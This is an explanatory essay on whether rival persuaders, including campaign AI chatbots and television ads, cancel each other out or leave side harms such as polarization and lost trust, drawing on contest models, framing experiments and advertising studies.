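# Do opposing AI persuaders cancel out, or do they harm the people they target?

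## What it means for opposing persuaders to cancel out

Political campaigns in the United States now use AI chatbots to text with voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million people it had picked out as undecided. A "virtual assistant" was available to answer their questions, and more than 10,000 people replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Campaigns in both parties have adopted similar tools, though Republicans have moved faster, according to experts in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). In West Virginia, the team of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress, texts voters with chatbots even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI," according to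 CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

Suppose an undecided voter gets texts from two rival campaigns' chatbots on the same evening and replies to both. One says its candidate's tax plan will save her money. The other says the plan will close her local clinic. She passes each argument on to the opposing chatbot, and each answers within seconds. Which candidate, if either, does she favor afterward?

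On one reassuring view, a person targeted by two equally good persuaders on opposite sides ends up about where she started, and it hardly matters how strongly each one pushes her. Whether this is right matters a lot because AI is becoming more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems changed people's minds more than human experts did, and part of the effect remained five to ten months later. If opposing AI persuaders cancel out, a society can live with very persuasive AI as long as every side has it, but if they don't, giving it to everyone could make matters worse.

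### Pushes that offset, and what they leave behind

A *persuader* is a person, an organisation or an AI system that tries to move an audience towards an assigned side. Its *gross effect* is how far it moves opinion when nobody answers it. The *net effect* is how far opinion has moved after both sides have spoken. Two persuaders *cancel* when their net effect is near zero but neither gross effect is.

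That last condition matters because opinion also stays put when neither side's messages have any effect, and researchers can't distinguish the two cases from a poll at the end of the campaign. They would have to randomly assign people to four groups: one that hears nothing, one that hears only the first side, one that hears only the second, and one that hears both. Real elections rarely allow this. Taylor won her race easily, but her win doesn't measure the chatbot's gross effect, since nobody knows how the same voters would have voted without the texts.

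Opposing persuaders can also cause *side harms*, which remain even if average opinion doesn't move. These include polarization, fatigue, false beliefs, lost trust and wasted spending. An invented example shows how such harms can be missed by looking only at the average. A hundred people rate a ballot measure from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for), all starting at 50. Campaign A's chatbot alone would move each person up 5 points, and Campaign B's alone would move each person down 5.

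Now if both chatbots talk to all hundred people, and each person listens to both and gives them equal weight, everyone goes up 5 and down 5 and finishes at 50. The net effect is zero, and the people agree with each other as much as they did before.

But each person may go along with only one chatbot (the one from the party they like, or the one that texted first) and ignore the other. Fifty people finish at 55 and fifty at 45. The average is still 50, so a poll that reports only averages would show the same result as it did for the people who listened to both. But the two halves of the audience, who used to agree, are now 10 points apart.

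In a third version, each chatbot also accuses the other campaign of lying. Suppose the hundred people start out trusting each campaign at 60 out of 100, and each accusation lowers trust in its target by 15 points. Everyone may still finish at 50 on the ballot measure, because those arguments offset as before, but trust in both campaigns falls to 45. The accusations are equally strong and come from opposite sides, but they don't cancel because one lowers trust in A and the other lowers trust in B. To cancel, they would have to move the same quantity in opposite directions.

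People use the word "polarization" for more than one of these harms. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) distinguishes the spread of opinion in a population, the distance between the average members of two parties, and the dislike each camp feels for the other. When the audience splits into 45s and 55s, the spread grows, and if the two halves are the two parties, so does the distance between them. Mudslinging can increase dislike without changing anyone's view of the ballot measure.

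### The arithmetic of a persuasion contest

It may seem odd that anyone would pay for messages that cancel. The usual explanation comes from a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Economists still use it widely, for instance in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, opens with its simplest case: two parties that buy advertising to win office. (Television campaigns and the rivalry between brands are real contests of roughly this shape.)

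Side A sends x messages and side B sends y. Each message costs c, and winning is worth V to either side. A's chance of winning is simply its share of all the messages, x/(x + y); if nobody sends anything, a coin toss decides. A's expected payoff is therefore

V · x/(x + y) − c · x

A takes B's messages as given and keeps adding its own until one more would cost as much as it brings in. What one more message brings in is the derivative of the first term, so A stops where

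V · y/(x + y)² = c

B does the same sum with the letters swapped and stops where V · x/(x + y)² = c. Both expressions equal c, so they equal each other, which forces x = y. Putting x in place of y gives V · x/(4x²) = c, and so

x = y = V/(4c)

At c apiece, those messages cost each side V/4, and each side wins half the time. Each can expect V/2 − V/4 = V/4, half of what it would expect if both stayed silent and a coin toss decided the winner. Corchón points out that equal rivals would all be better off if the contest were banned. But neither side will stop on its own, because a single message wins the whole prize against a silent opponent. The messages cancel out in their effect on who wins. Either side's messages, unanswered, would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, but when both sides send them, the chance stays at 50%.

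Now look at the spending, V/4. The price of a message doesn't appear in it. Cheaper messages do not save the campaigns any money, because each side puts the whole saving into volume. Take a prize worth $1 million, an electorate of 500,000, and an AI system that cuts the cost of a message a hundredfold, from a dollar to a cent:

| Price of a message | Messages from A | Messages from B | Spending by each side | A's chance of winning | Messages per voter |
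|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for both sides | 250,000 | 250,000 | $250,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 cent for both sides | 25 million | 25 million | $250,000 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 cent for A, $1 for B | about 980,000 | about 9,800 | about $9,800 | 99% | about 2 |

When both sides get the AI system, their spending and odds of winning don't change, but voters get a hundred times as many messages. When only A gets it, Corchón's formulas for unequal costs imply that A wins almost every time. Both sides spend little, though, and voters get relatively few messages, because B is unlikely to win and A therefore doesn't need to try hard. So in this model, the obvious remedy for one-sided persuasion, which is to give the other side the system too, greatly increases the number of messages voters get.

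Opposing messages can cancel out even when one side starts ahead. Corchón also works through a contest in which one side has a chance of, say, 70% if nobody advertises. As long as the two sides face the same costs and want the prize equally, they again send the same number of messages, and the favourite still has a 70% chance. This doesn't carry over to three contenders, where persuasion can lower the weakest one's chance even when nobody has better technology. In Corchón's example, two candidates start at 37.5% each and a third at 25%. After all three have chosen their best level of effort, the leaders have 43% each and the third has 14%.

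### What the model assumes

The formula depends only on the *ratio* of messages: 200 against 100 gives the same odds as 2 million against 1 million. Hirshleifer, another economist, objected in 1989 that success might depend on the *difference* instead, which would change the results a good deal. Under the ratio rule, the two sides never both stay silent for long, because a single message wins against none. Under Hirshleifer's difference rule, a side that is level with its rival gains the same small amount from one extra message however many both have already sent. If a message costs more than that gain is worth, both sides stay silent. A steep price cut could then start a war of messages where there was none, which can't happen under Tullock's ratio rule.

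The assumption of unlimited attention is shakier. In the model, the hundredth message to a voter counts as much as the first, but in Wisconsin about 1% of the people who got a text replied. One woman in Cleveland, who gets up to five political texts a day, told NPR that they make her "super, super annoyed". Limited attention doesn't necessarily change the even odds, because if voters read a random handful of the messages they get, both sides' messages are equally likely to go unread. But most of the messages then benefit nobody, and they may keep voters from noticing messages from people who aren't campaigning.

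Scarce attention also keeps the price of a message from falling a hundredfold. A campaign has to pay to get a voter into a conversation before a chatbot can persuade her, and AI reduces that cost much less than it reduces the cost of writing. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) combined these two costs in a simulation and estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with chatbots, against $100 with ordinary campaign methods. If those figures are taken as the price c, the model predicts between a third more messages and twice as many, far short of a hundred times as many. The estimate comes from early-2025 systems, and Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow as models improved and more people used chatbots. Still, as late as November 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that the strong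 effects found in studies had not appeared outside them.

The odds are even only if both sides are also equally skilled. If AI makes both sides' messages twice as persuasive, the ratio doesn't change and neither does the result. If it helps one side more, that side gains an advantage, much as it would by paying less. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, study rivals who differ in strength, in how much they want the prize and in bargaining power, and real rivals usually differ in at least one of these. Equal access to the best AI might not be enough either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that when both sides depend on the most capable systems, leverage passes to whoever builds and controls those systems. A two-player model doesn't include this third party.

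The biggest omission in Tullock's contest model is the content of messages. A message works like a lottery ticket, only raising its sender's chance of winning. It can't be true or false, the voter can't learn anything from it, and the model doesn't count the time she spends on it. The only harmful side effect the model captures is wasted spending.

### Cancelling, harm or a better-informed audience

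When messages have content, opposing persuaders can do more than offset each other. They may simply cancel, like the chatbots whose hundred listeners all went back to 50 unharmed. They may also harm the audience by dividing it, wearing it out, giving it false beliefs or teaching it to trust nobody, and this can happen whether or not the average moves.

Opposing persuaders may instead leave people better informed. Suppose the ballot measure in the example really would close the clinic. A has an incentive to have its chatbot omit this, B has an incentive to have its chatbot raise it, and A then has an incentive to test B's evidence. If the claim survives, opinion might fall from 50 to 35. This large net effect is good provided that these voters care about the clinic and that the claim survived because it was true, not because B's chatbot was more persuasive.

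A net effect near zero is therefore not always desirable. If A's claims are true and B's are false, perfect cancelling leaves the audience as ignorant as it was at the start. That may be acceptable for voters choosing between two reasonable sets of values, but it is worse for a jury deciding whether a drug caused an injury. It would also defeat the purpose of AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having two of them argue before a judge, because the judge would still have to guess which system was right.

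## Experiments that give people competing political messages

For more than twenty years, political scientists have tested whether opposing arguments cancel out, mostly by giving people written arguments in a survey and then asking their opinion. The arguments are usually *frames*, which present an issue in a way that stresses one consideration. For example, an extremist group's request to hold a rally can be framed as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

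Early framing experiments mostly gave each person a single frame, and opinion moved easily. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected in 2004 that politics rarely works this way, because opponents answer each other. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, they gave each person one frame, the opposite frame or both. A single frame pulled people towards its side, but people who heard both tended to choose the side that fit their existing values.

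Competing frames can move individuals even when average opinion stays the same, so they don't quite cancel out. Suppose people hear one argument for allowing a rally, based on liberty, and another for banning it, based on order. The half who care most about liberty move towards allowing the rally, and the half who care most about order move towards banning it. The spread of opinion grows, so by one common measure the two frames have polarized the audience. But each person arguably now holds a position that suits her better. A wider spread can come from people working out what they think, as well as from each camp listening only to its own side.

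### Strong frames and weak ones

Sniderman and Theriault tested opposing frames of similar strength and gave them equal exposure. But in real campaigns, one side may have a better argument, or more money to repeat a worse one. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, set out to study these unequal contests as well, using adults and college students and two issues: a proposal to limit urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally.

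In a pretest, a separate group of people rated how effective various frames were. The strong frame in favour of limits on urban growth was that they would preserve open space, and the strong frame against was that they would raise housing costs. The weak frame in favour was about building a sense of community, and the weak frame against was about whether voters were competent to decide such a technical matter. For the rally, the strong frames were free speech and public safety.

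Chong and Druckman then randomly assigned other people to different mixes of frames. A control group read only a description of the issue. Some people got one frame, some got opposing frames of equal strength, and some got a strong frame against a weak one. They also varied how often each frame appeared, so that one side's might appear twice and the other's once. With these groups, they could measure both gross and net effects.

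Strong frames shifted opinion when people read them without an opposing frame, while weak frames had little effect. When people read strong frames on both sides, the effects largely cancelled, leaving opinion close to the control group's. When people read a strong frame and an opposing weak one, opinion moved toward the strong frame, even if they had read the weak one more often. Chong and Druckman concluded that the quality of a frame matters more than how often people hear it, and that competition changes the influence of framing without eliminating it.

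In some combinations, the weak frame backfired and moved people toward the other side. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everyone starts at 50 on the ballot measure from the previous section. Alone, a strong argument in favour moves people to 55 and a weak argument against moves them to 49. If the two effects simply added, people who heard both would end up at 54. In a backfire they would end up at, say, 57, which is higher than if they had heard only the argument in favour. Chong and Druckman's explanation is that competition prompts people to compare arguments, and a weak argument counts against its own side when it appears next to a strong one.

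These results count against the contest model in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the messages. In that model, a side that sends twice as many messages as its opponent has a two-in-three chance of winning, but in these experiments, doubling a weak message added little. If that holds outside the survey, AI matters more for making messages better, or for finding a strong frame that a campaign's staff had missed, than for making messages cheaper to produce. However, the experiments tested only a little repetition, so they don't show what happens when someone hears the same weak argument a hundred times.

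The winning argument was better only in the sense that people in a pretest found it effective, so the results don't show that truth wins. In a review article published the same year, Chong and Druckman warned against confusing strong frames with intellectually or morally superior ones, since a strong frame can rest on exaggeration or lies. An audience that reliably follows the strongest frame will therefore follow a false one whenever it is the strongest.

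### What happens when the messages come days apart

People in the 2007 experiments read both sides in one sitting, but during a campaign that lasts months, a voter may hear one side in September and the other in October. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) ran two experiments that spread the messages out, one on the Patriot Act (the US anti-terrorism law of 2001) and one on urban growth. Competing messages again neutralized one another when people received them at the same time. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave much more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

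A made-up example shows why. Suppose each of two opposing frames moves opinion by 8 points on the day it is read, and three-quarters of that effect is gone two weeks later. Someone who reads both on the same day ends up where she started. If she reads the argument in favour first and the argument against two weeks later, only 2 points remain from the first when the second moves her the full 8, so she ends up 6 points against, even though the frames are equally strong. The last persuader to reach her has the advantage if she votes that day, but the lead shrinks to 1.5 points if she votes two weeks later.

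If half the audience reads the two frames in the reverse order, the average stays the same, but the two halves end up 12 points apart only because of the order in which they read the arguments. They have no good reason to disagree, unlike the people whose opinions divided according to their values.

Not everyone forgets like this. Psychologists distinguish between people who form an opinion as information comes in and then keep it, and people who put an opinion together from whatever they remember when asked. Chong and Druckman induced this difference in the Patriot Act experiment by asking some people to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, and others to rate only how dynamic the wording was. The first group had more stable opinions and gave disproportionate weight to what they had heard earlier. They resisted the latest message, but the two sides didn't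 cancel out for them either, because the side they heard first had the advantage.

*Counter-Framing Effects* (Chong and Druckman, 2013) reports that the best time to answer an opponent depends on the audience. People who are strongly motivated to form opinions tend to defend the position they took after the first frame, so a late reply may reach them after they have committed to it. Less motivated people tend to go along with whatever they heard most recently, so a late reply can work very well on them. It is therefore hard for a campaign to know when to reply if it can't tell the two groups apart.

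Two chatbots that answer each other within seconds come close to the simultaneous condition, where cancelling is most likely, but only if the voter goes back and forth between them on the same evening, as the undecided voter in the previous section did. Order would also matter less if the effects of AI conversations faded more slowly than those of these written frames, because more of the early message's effect would remain when the late one arrived.

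### When one of the messages is true

Opposing arguments that cancel out are more troubling when a question has a known answer than when it depends partly on values, as the question of whether a city should limit its growth does. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, ran an online experiment with more than 2,000 Americans. They asked participants to estimate what share of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change, showed them one or more messages, and asked again.

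The true message was that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The false one came from a real petition, the Oregon Global Warming Petition Project, whose organisers claim that over 31,000 American scientists reject the evidence for catastrophic human-caused warming. Van der Linden and colleagues chose it because an earlier survey had found it to be especially persuasive misinformation. Some people also got either a general or a detailed warning between the two messages. The general warning was that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree. The detailed warning added facts about the petition, for instance that some signatures were fake and that fewer than 1% of signatories had a background in climate science.

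| What people saw | Change in their estimate of scientific agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The consensus message only | +19.7 |
| The petition only | −9.0 |
| The consensus message, then the petition | +0.5 |
| The consensus message, a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The consensus message, a detailed warning, then the petition | +12.7 |

By the definition used so far, the two messages cancelled almost completely, even though the true message was about twice as strong as the false one. Adding their separately measured effects predicts a gain of nearly 11 points, but the actual gain was half a point. The petition lowered estimates by 9 points on its own and by about 19 when it followed the consensus message. Perhaps people who had just raised their estimates had more room to lower them. The petition may also have had more influence because it came second. Or people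 may have taken the two messages together as a sign that scientists disagree, which is the impression the petition's organisers want to give.

When the two messages cancel out, the side spreading the falsehood can still benefit. People who saw both messages ended up about as wrong as they had started, so the false message erased the true message's gains. If the side spreading the falsehood wants to delay a policy, it only has to leave people unsure what scientists think, without convincing them that scientists agree with it.

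The warnings preserved between a third and two-thirds of the gain, and they worked across the political spectrum. In later experiments, AI systems also corrected false beliefs in conversation. But warnings protect people only if whoever issues them is honest and knows in advance which falsehood is coming. The petition's organisers could also warn people that politically motivated groups exaggerate the consensus. If both sides issued warnings, they could easily discredit each other and leave people trusting neither, but the experiment didn't test this.

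### Party conflict changes which arguments count

In all these experiments, people got arguments with little indication of who was behind them, but voters usually know which party is on which side. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) added that information to contests between strong and weak frames. The issues were offshore oil and gas drilling, and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the United States as children. Some participants learned nothing about the parties' positions. Others learned which party supported the proposal and which opposed it, and read either that the parties were not far apart or that they were far apart and internally united.

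People tended to follow the stronger argument when the parties weren't far apart, even if it went against their own party's position. When the parties were far apart, people followed their party, and the strength of the arguments mattered much less. They were also more confident in these opinions, although they based them less on the substance of the issue.

So a strong frame may fail to beat a weak one because the audience has stopped comparing them. A poll of the polarized group might show an unchanged average even though Democrats and Republicans had moved in opposite directions. The party labels would have pushed them apart, while the arguments had too little effect for the result to count as cancellation. The added confidence is a further harm, since someone who is sure of her opinion has less reason to listen to the next argument. A chatbot that texts on behalf of a party's candidate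 attaches the party label to its messages, however good its arguments are.

News about polarization seems to affect people differently from the parties' own conflict. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that stories about a deeply divided *public* put people off and lead them to moderate their positions on issues, but also increase their dislike of the other party. Someone who measured only positions on issues would conclude that the coverage had brought people together.

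### Captive audiences

The obvious objection to this literature is that participants read the opposing argument because a researcher put it in front of them. Outside a survey, they might have skipped it or never come across it, in which case the two messages could not cancel out.

Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) ran an experiment on health care policy over several sessions and let some participants choose what to read in between. In earlier studies, participants who had no such choice had mostly moved towards the latest frame. Those who could choose instead kept the opinion they had formed after the first frame and rejected later ones. Druckman and colleagues attributed this to biased searching, in which people who already leaned one way looked for more material on that side. The effect was about as large as if the researchers had repeated the early frame several times.

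Giving both sides equally good persuaders and equal access to the audience isn't enough to make them cancel out if people decide whom to hear out based on who reached them first. If each side reaches half the audience first, the audience may split into opposite camps. If one side reaches nearly everyone first, the other side's equally good arguments may go mostly unread.

Choice also limits the harm either side can do, because many people will choose to hear neither. Most of the Wisconsin voters who got a text about the chatbot didn't reply. The survey experiments are a better guide to the few who did, though even those voters could stop reading at any time.

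## Television advertising in United States elections

Television ads are harder to avoid than a chatbot's texts. They interrupt programmes that people chose for other reasons, so a viewer in a contested state sees both candidates' ads whether or not she wants to. Researchers can also compare the ads with actual votes rather than survey answers.

The two sides usually air similar numbers of ads. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) counted the ads that local stations broadcast in the last two months of campaigns from 2000 to 2018. In Senate races, the average county's stations carried 1,758 ads for the Democrat and 1,637 for the Republican.

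Suppose 1,000 unanswered ads add half a percentage point to a candidate's vote share, close to what Sides and colleagues found for the Senate. The Democrat's ads alone would then gain almost 0.9 points. The Republican's ads would take back about 0.8, leaving a net effect of 0.06. It would be hard to tell from the result alone that the 3,395 ads had any effect. Yet if the Republican had not advertised, the Democrat would have gained nearly a point, enough to decide a close race.

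To measure the ads' effect, researchers therefore need to study places where one side advertised much more than the other. They also need to rule out that that side advertised more there because it was already doing well.

### Neighbouring counties with different ads

Sides and colleagues studied more than 4,500 races, from president down to state treasurer. For each county, they subtracted the number of Republican ads from the number of Democratic ads over the last 64 days of the campaign, including ads from parties and outside groups. They estimated how much the Democrat's share of the two-party vote rose as that difference grew.

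One of their designs follows all counties over time. It adjusts for each county's usual political lean and for anything that affected the whole state that year, such as a strong candidate or a statewide swing. It then tests whether a county votes more Democratic than usual, compared with the rest of its state, when Democrats' lead in ads on its stations is unusually large.

The other design compares neighbouring counties in different media markets. The ratings company Nielsen assigns nearly every county to one market, usually centred on a big city, and campaigns buy ads for a whole market at a time. Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania are next to each other and largely rural, and both gave Mitt Romney about 58% of their vote in 2012. But Indiana County gets its television from Pittsburgh and Cambria County from Johnstown and Altoona, so their residents can see different numbers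 of ads. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018), which uses this design, reports that the counties along a border hold on average only about 5% of their markets' population. A campaign is therefore unlikely to have chosen its ads with those counties in mind.

These precautions greatly reduce the estimated effect. When Sides and colleagues compared counties in presidential elections without adjusting for how each one usually votes, a lead of 1,000 ads was associated with 1.6 more points of the vote. In the border comparison, the gain was 0.2 points. If campaigns simply advertised where their support was already growing, a county's future ads would predict its current vote, but Sides and colleagues found that they didn't.

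The main estimates use only the difference between the two sides' ad counts, so a county with 5,000 ads against 4,000 counts the same as one with 1,000 against none. This is correct only if a Democratic ad and a Republican ad offset each other exactly. The estimates therefore measure the effect of airing more ads than the other side, but not whether 4,000 ads from each side leave the audience unchanged.

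### What a lead is worth

The table shows the gain from airing 1,000 more ads than the opponent, and each range runs from one design's estimate to the other's. A lead of 1,000 ads is ordinary in a Senate race but very large in a race for state treasurer, so the table also shows a more typical lead for each office (one standard deviation across counties) and the gain it would produce at the same rates.

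| Office | Vote share gained per 1,000 more ads (percentage points) | Typical lead (ads) | Value of a typical lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.18–0.27 | 1,180 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Senate | 0.38–0.55 | 1,210 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Governor | 0.55–0.87 | 1,210 | 0.7–1.1 |
| House | 0.84–0.91 | 560 | 0.5 |
| State attorney general | 1.9–2.6 | 410 | 0.8–1.1 |
| State treasurer | 3.4–3.5 | 210 | 0.7 |

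Each ad has a larger effect in less prominent races, probably because voters know less about the candidates. In the national election surveys that Sides and colleagues used, only 1% of people couldn't say how warmly they felt about the presidential candidates, compared with 20% for Senate candidates and 31% for House candidates.

Between September 14 and October 11, 2026, stations broadcast about 277,000 ads for Republican Senate candidates and 209,000 for Democrats, according to two two-week counts in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). If the Republican lead of 68,000 ads had been spread evenly over 68 media markets, it would have come to 1,000 ads in each and gained each Republican between 0.38 and 0.55 percentage points of the vote. In a state with 3 million voters, that is roughly 11,000 to 17,000 votes, and the margin changes by twice as much because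 the Democrat loses what the Republican gains.

If the Democrats had aired nothing, the same 277,000 Republican ads would have gained the party 46,000 to 67,000 votes in that state, assuming every ad counts equally. So the Democratic ads cancelled about three-quarters of the Republican ads' gross effect.

Real leads vary much more than this. In late October, 93% of the money spent on ads in Georgia's Senate race favoured the Democrat, while Michigan's was split almost equally, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). A lead in spending can also exaggerate the lead in ads. Political Wire's *Democrats Get More Bang for Their Ad Buck* (2026) reports that across nine competitive Senate races, Republicans had 60% of the spending by the end of September but only 54% of the ads, because outside groups pay market rates while candidates are legally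 entitled to the lowest ones.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress even though Republicans spent more on ads, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Take Both Chambers as Republicans Outspend Them on Ads* (2026). This doesn't show that the Republican ads failed, since Democrats might have won by more without them.

### Returns that barely diminish, and effects that fade

Sides and colleagues found that vote share rose roughly in proportion to a candidate's lead in advertising. Returns seemed to shrink only at very high levels of advertising, where another ad still usually helped. Spenkuch and Toniatti also found roughly constant returns in presidential races. In this respect, advertising looks more like Hirshleifer's version of the contest model, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' messages, than like the version in which it depends on their ratio.

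With constant returns, the ten-thousandth vote costs as much as the first, so a campaign has no obvious point at which to stop buying ads. Using 2016 ad prices, Sides and colleagues estimated that one more vote cost about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a governor's race. Chen and colleagues' simulated cost for chatbots was lower. At the highest levels of spending, the two sides usually match each other, so the extra ads rarely give either much of a lead.

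The timing of ads matters more than their volume. Summer ads had no effect on the result, while September ads had about the same effect as October ads. A candidate who advertises heavily in July and stops by October therefore hasn't offset the opponent's ads. This fits Chong and Druckman's finding that opposing messages offset each other best when people receive them together.

Gerber and colleagues (2011) found that effects fade even faster. Eleven months before the 2006 election for governor of Texas, they randomly assigned when an ad campaign would run in each of 18 media markets, and surveyed people while it ran. According to Spenkuch and Toniatti's summary, the ads had a sizeable effect on attitudes, but almost all of it disappeared within one to two weeks.

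If ads always faded that quickly, September's ads should have had much less effect than October's by election day. Perhaps people retain what they learn better when they will use it soon, and in Texas the vote was almost a year away. Alternatively, Spenkuch and Toniatti suggest that ads influence who votes as well as what people think, and that the effect on who votes lasts longer.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

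Spenkuch and Toniatti studied the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, using Nielsen's data on how many people were watching when each ad ran. When the average citizen saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the gap between their vote shares moved about half a percentage point toward the candidate with more ads. That is equivalent to a change of about a quarter of a point in one candidate's share, which is close to the 0.22 points that Sides and colleagues estimate for a comparable lead, using their own conversion.

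Studies disagree about how television ads change vote shares. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared registered Democrats and Republicans who lived close together but on opposite sides of a television market border. Where one party had more ads, its supporters became more likely to vote relative to the other party's supporters. Total turnout barely changed, so ads may bring out one party's supporters while discouraging a similar number of the other's. They concluded that this change in who votes could explain much of the effect on vote shares.

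Sides and colleagues looked for the same pattern in county turnout records from 2008 to 2018. They found a small relationship across all counties and none in the border comparison. If a Democratic Senate candidate's ads brought more Democrats to the polls, the Democrat running for governor should benefit too, but they found no consistent benefit. Together with the larger effects in obscure races, this is good evidence that ads for lower offices work mainly by persuading people. In presidential races, where nearly everyone already has an opinion and the effect is much smaller, turnout could still account for a good part of the effect.

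Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of experiments found that contact from campaigns in general elections, such as canvassing and mail, changes how people vote very little, and perhaps not at all. It seems puzzling that television advertising would work when a conversation at the door has so little effect.

The small size of the effects is part of the answer. A lead of 1,000 ads in a presidential race is worth about 0.2 points, and a simple experiment would need about a million people in each of its two groups to detect a difference that small reliably. An experiment on canvassing can therefore find no effect even if canvassing works about as well as a lead of 1,000 ads. The amount of contact also differs. A canvasser usually knocks once, while a lead of 1,000 ads in 2012 meant that the average person saw one presidential candidate's ads 30 to 40 more times than the other's. That figure is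 based on an estimate by Sides and colleagues that each ad reached 3% to 4% of the audience.

Party labels are another possible explanation. Kalla and Broockman found that contact works more consistently in primaries, where voters can't simply choose their own party's candidate. But Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, found effects on vote share about as large as those found in general elections. They combined surveys of more than 800,000 people and focused on ads that spilled over into states with no primary coming up, since media markets often cross state lines. If party labels were the main obstacle to persuasion, ads should have had much larger effects in these primaries.

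The ads in Gerber and colleagues' Texas experiment also faced less competition than those in the election studies. Average spending per market in the presidential races that Spenkuch and Toniatti studied was more than ten times as high as in the experiment. The Texas result is closer to a gross effect, measured while few other political ads were running, and it vanished within two weeks. The estimates from real elections show the effect of advertising more than an opponent when many ads are running. These differences reconcile most of the results, though the argument over persuasion and turnout remains open.

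### Ads that rally both camps

The votes an ad wins and loses within its own audience can also offset each other. Shelton found that political ads rally a candidate's supporters and provoke an equal backlash. This would leave average opinion unchanged even if the other side never advertised.

Suppose an ad for A raises A's rating by 2 points among A's supporters and lowers it by 2 points among B's. An ad for B raises B's rating by 2 points among B's supporters and lowers it by 2 points among A's. After both ads, each candidate's average rating is unchanged. But A's supporters now rate A 2 points higher and B 2 points lower, so the gap between their ratings of the two candidates has grown by 4 points. The gap has grown by the same amount among B's supporters. B's ad has doubled the polarization that A's ad caused, measured in feelings about the candidates rather than views on issues.

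*Mobilization and Counter-Mobilization* (Heersink, Peterson and Peterson, 2018) makes a similar argument about candidates' visits during the 2016 presidential campaign. A visit may energise both a candidate's supporters and people who strongly dislike the candidate, but polls and vote totals show only the difference between the two effects.

In elections, any such backlash must be smaller than the gains in votes, because candidates with more ads do better. Ads also don't seem to bring large numbers of people from both camps to the polls. If they did, turnout would be higher where there were more ads, and Spenkuch and Toniatti found almost no such effect. If ads do polarize people, they probably do so mostly by changing how people feel about the candidates, which election returns don't measure.

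### Attack ads, trust and turnout

Outside groups spent 68% of their money in the 2026 House and Senate races opposing candidates rather than supporting them, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), a tally of federal filings. The share was 70% on the Republican side and 65% on the Democratic side.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether negative ads disgust people and keep them from voting, or inform and engage them. In 2007, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner pooled the available studies of negative campaigning and found no reliable evidence that it reduces turnout. They did find that it slightly lowers trust in government and people's sense that they can influence politics.

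Attacks weren't clearly a good way to win votes either. They usually made people think less of the target, but Bird and Peress note that the evidence that the attacker benefited was mixed, because voters may also think less of a candidate who attacks. Later findings are somewhat more favorable to negative ads. Bird and Peress cite a 2020 analysis of 59 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who found no significant difference between positive and negative ads, and a 2024 analysis of 146 experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, who found some evidence that positive ads work less well. Bird and Peress's own study of presidential primaries found that negative ads were more effective than positive ones.

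They also found that attacks by rivals reduced support only for candidates who were already polling well. Candidates with low poll numbers typically gained support, apparently because the attacks made them look like serious contenders.

Candidates have some reason to limit their attacks because attacking can make them look bad, but they can avoid that risk by leaving the attacks to outside groups. Research by Dowling and Wichowsky, also cited by Bird and Peress, suggests that these groups' ads are particularly effective because viewers are less likely to blame the candidate who benefits. The Wesleyan Media Project found that outside groups paid for 82% of the advertising in two weeks of Ohio's 2026 Senate race.

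When both sides run attack ads, the effects on the race may well cancel, but the loss of trust in government doesn't, because ads from either side reduce that trust. The measured loss is small, but studies that compare people who saw attack ads with people who didn't are poorly suited to measuring how decades of these ads have affected a whole country.

### Are voters tired of the ads?

In October 2026, as millions of dollars were being spent on ads in the Kansas Senate race, some voters there said they didn't trust political ads, while experts said the ads could still be effective (Keegan, 2026, *Millions in political ads flooding Kansas*). A few interviews can't establish how common this distrust is, and people who dislike ads may still respond to them.

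If voters stopped paying attention after seeing too many ads, each additional ad should gain fewer votes. The election studies found little such decline. They also found almost no drop in turnout where more ads ran, which we would expect if ads put voters off politics altogether. By these measures, fatigue hasn't done much to weaken television advertising, but the main estimates stop at 2018, and far more money has gone into ads since then.

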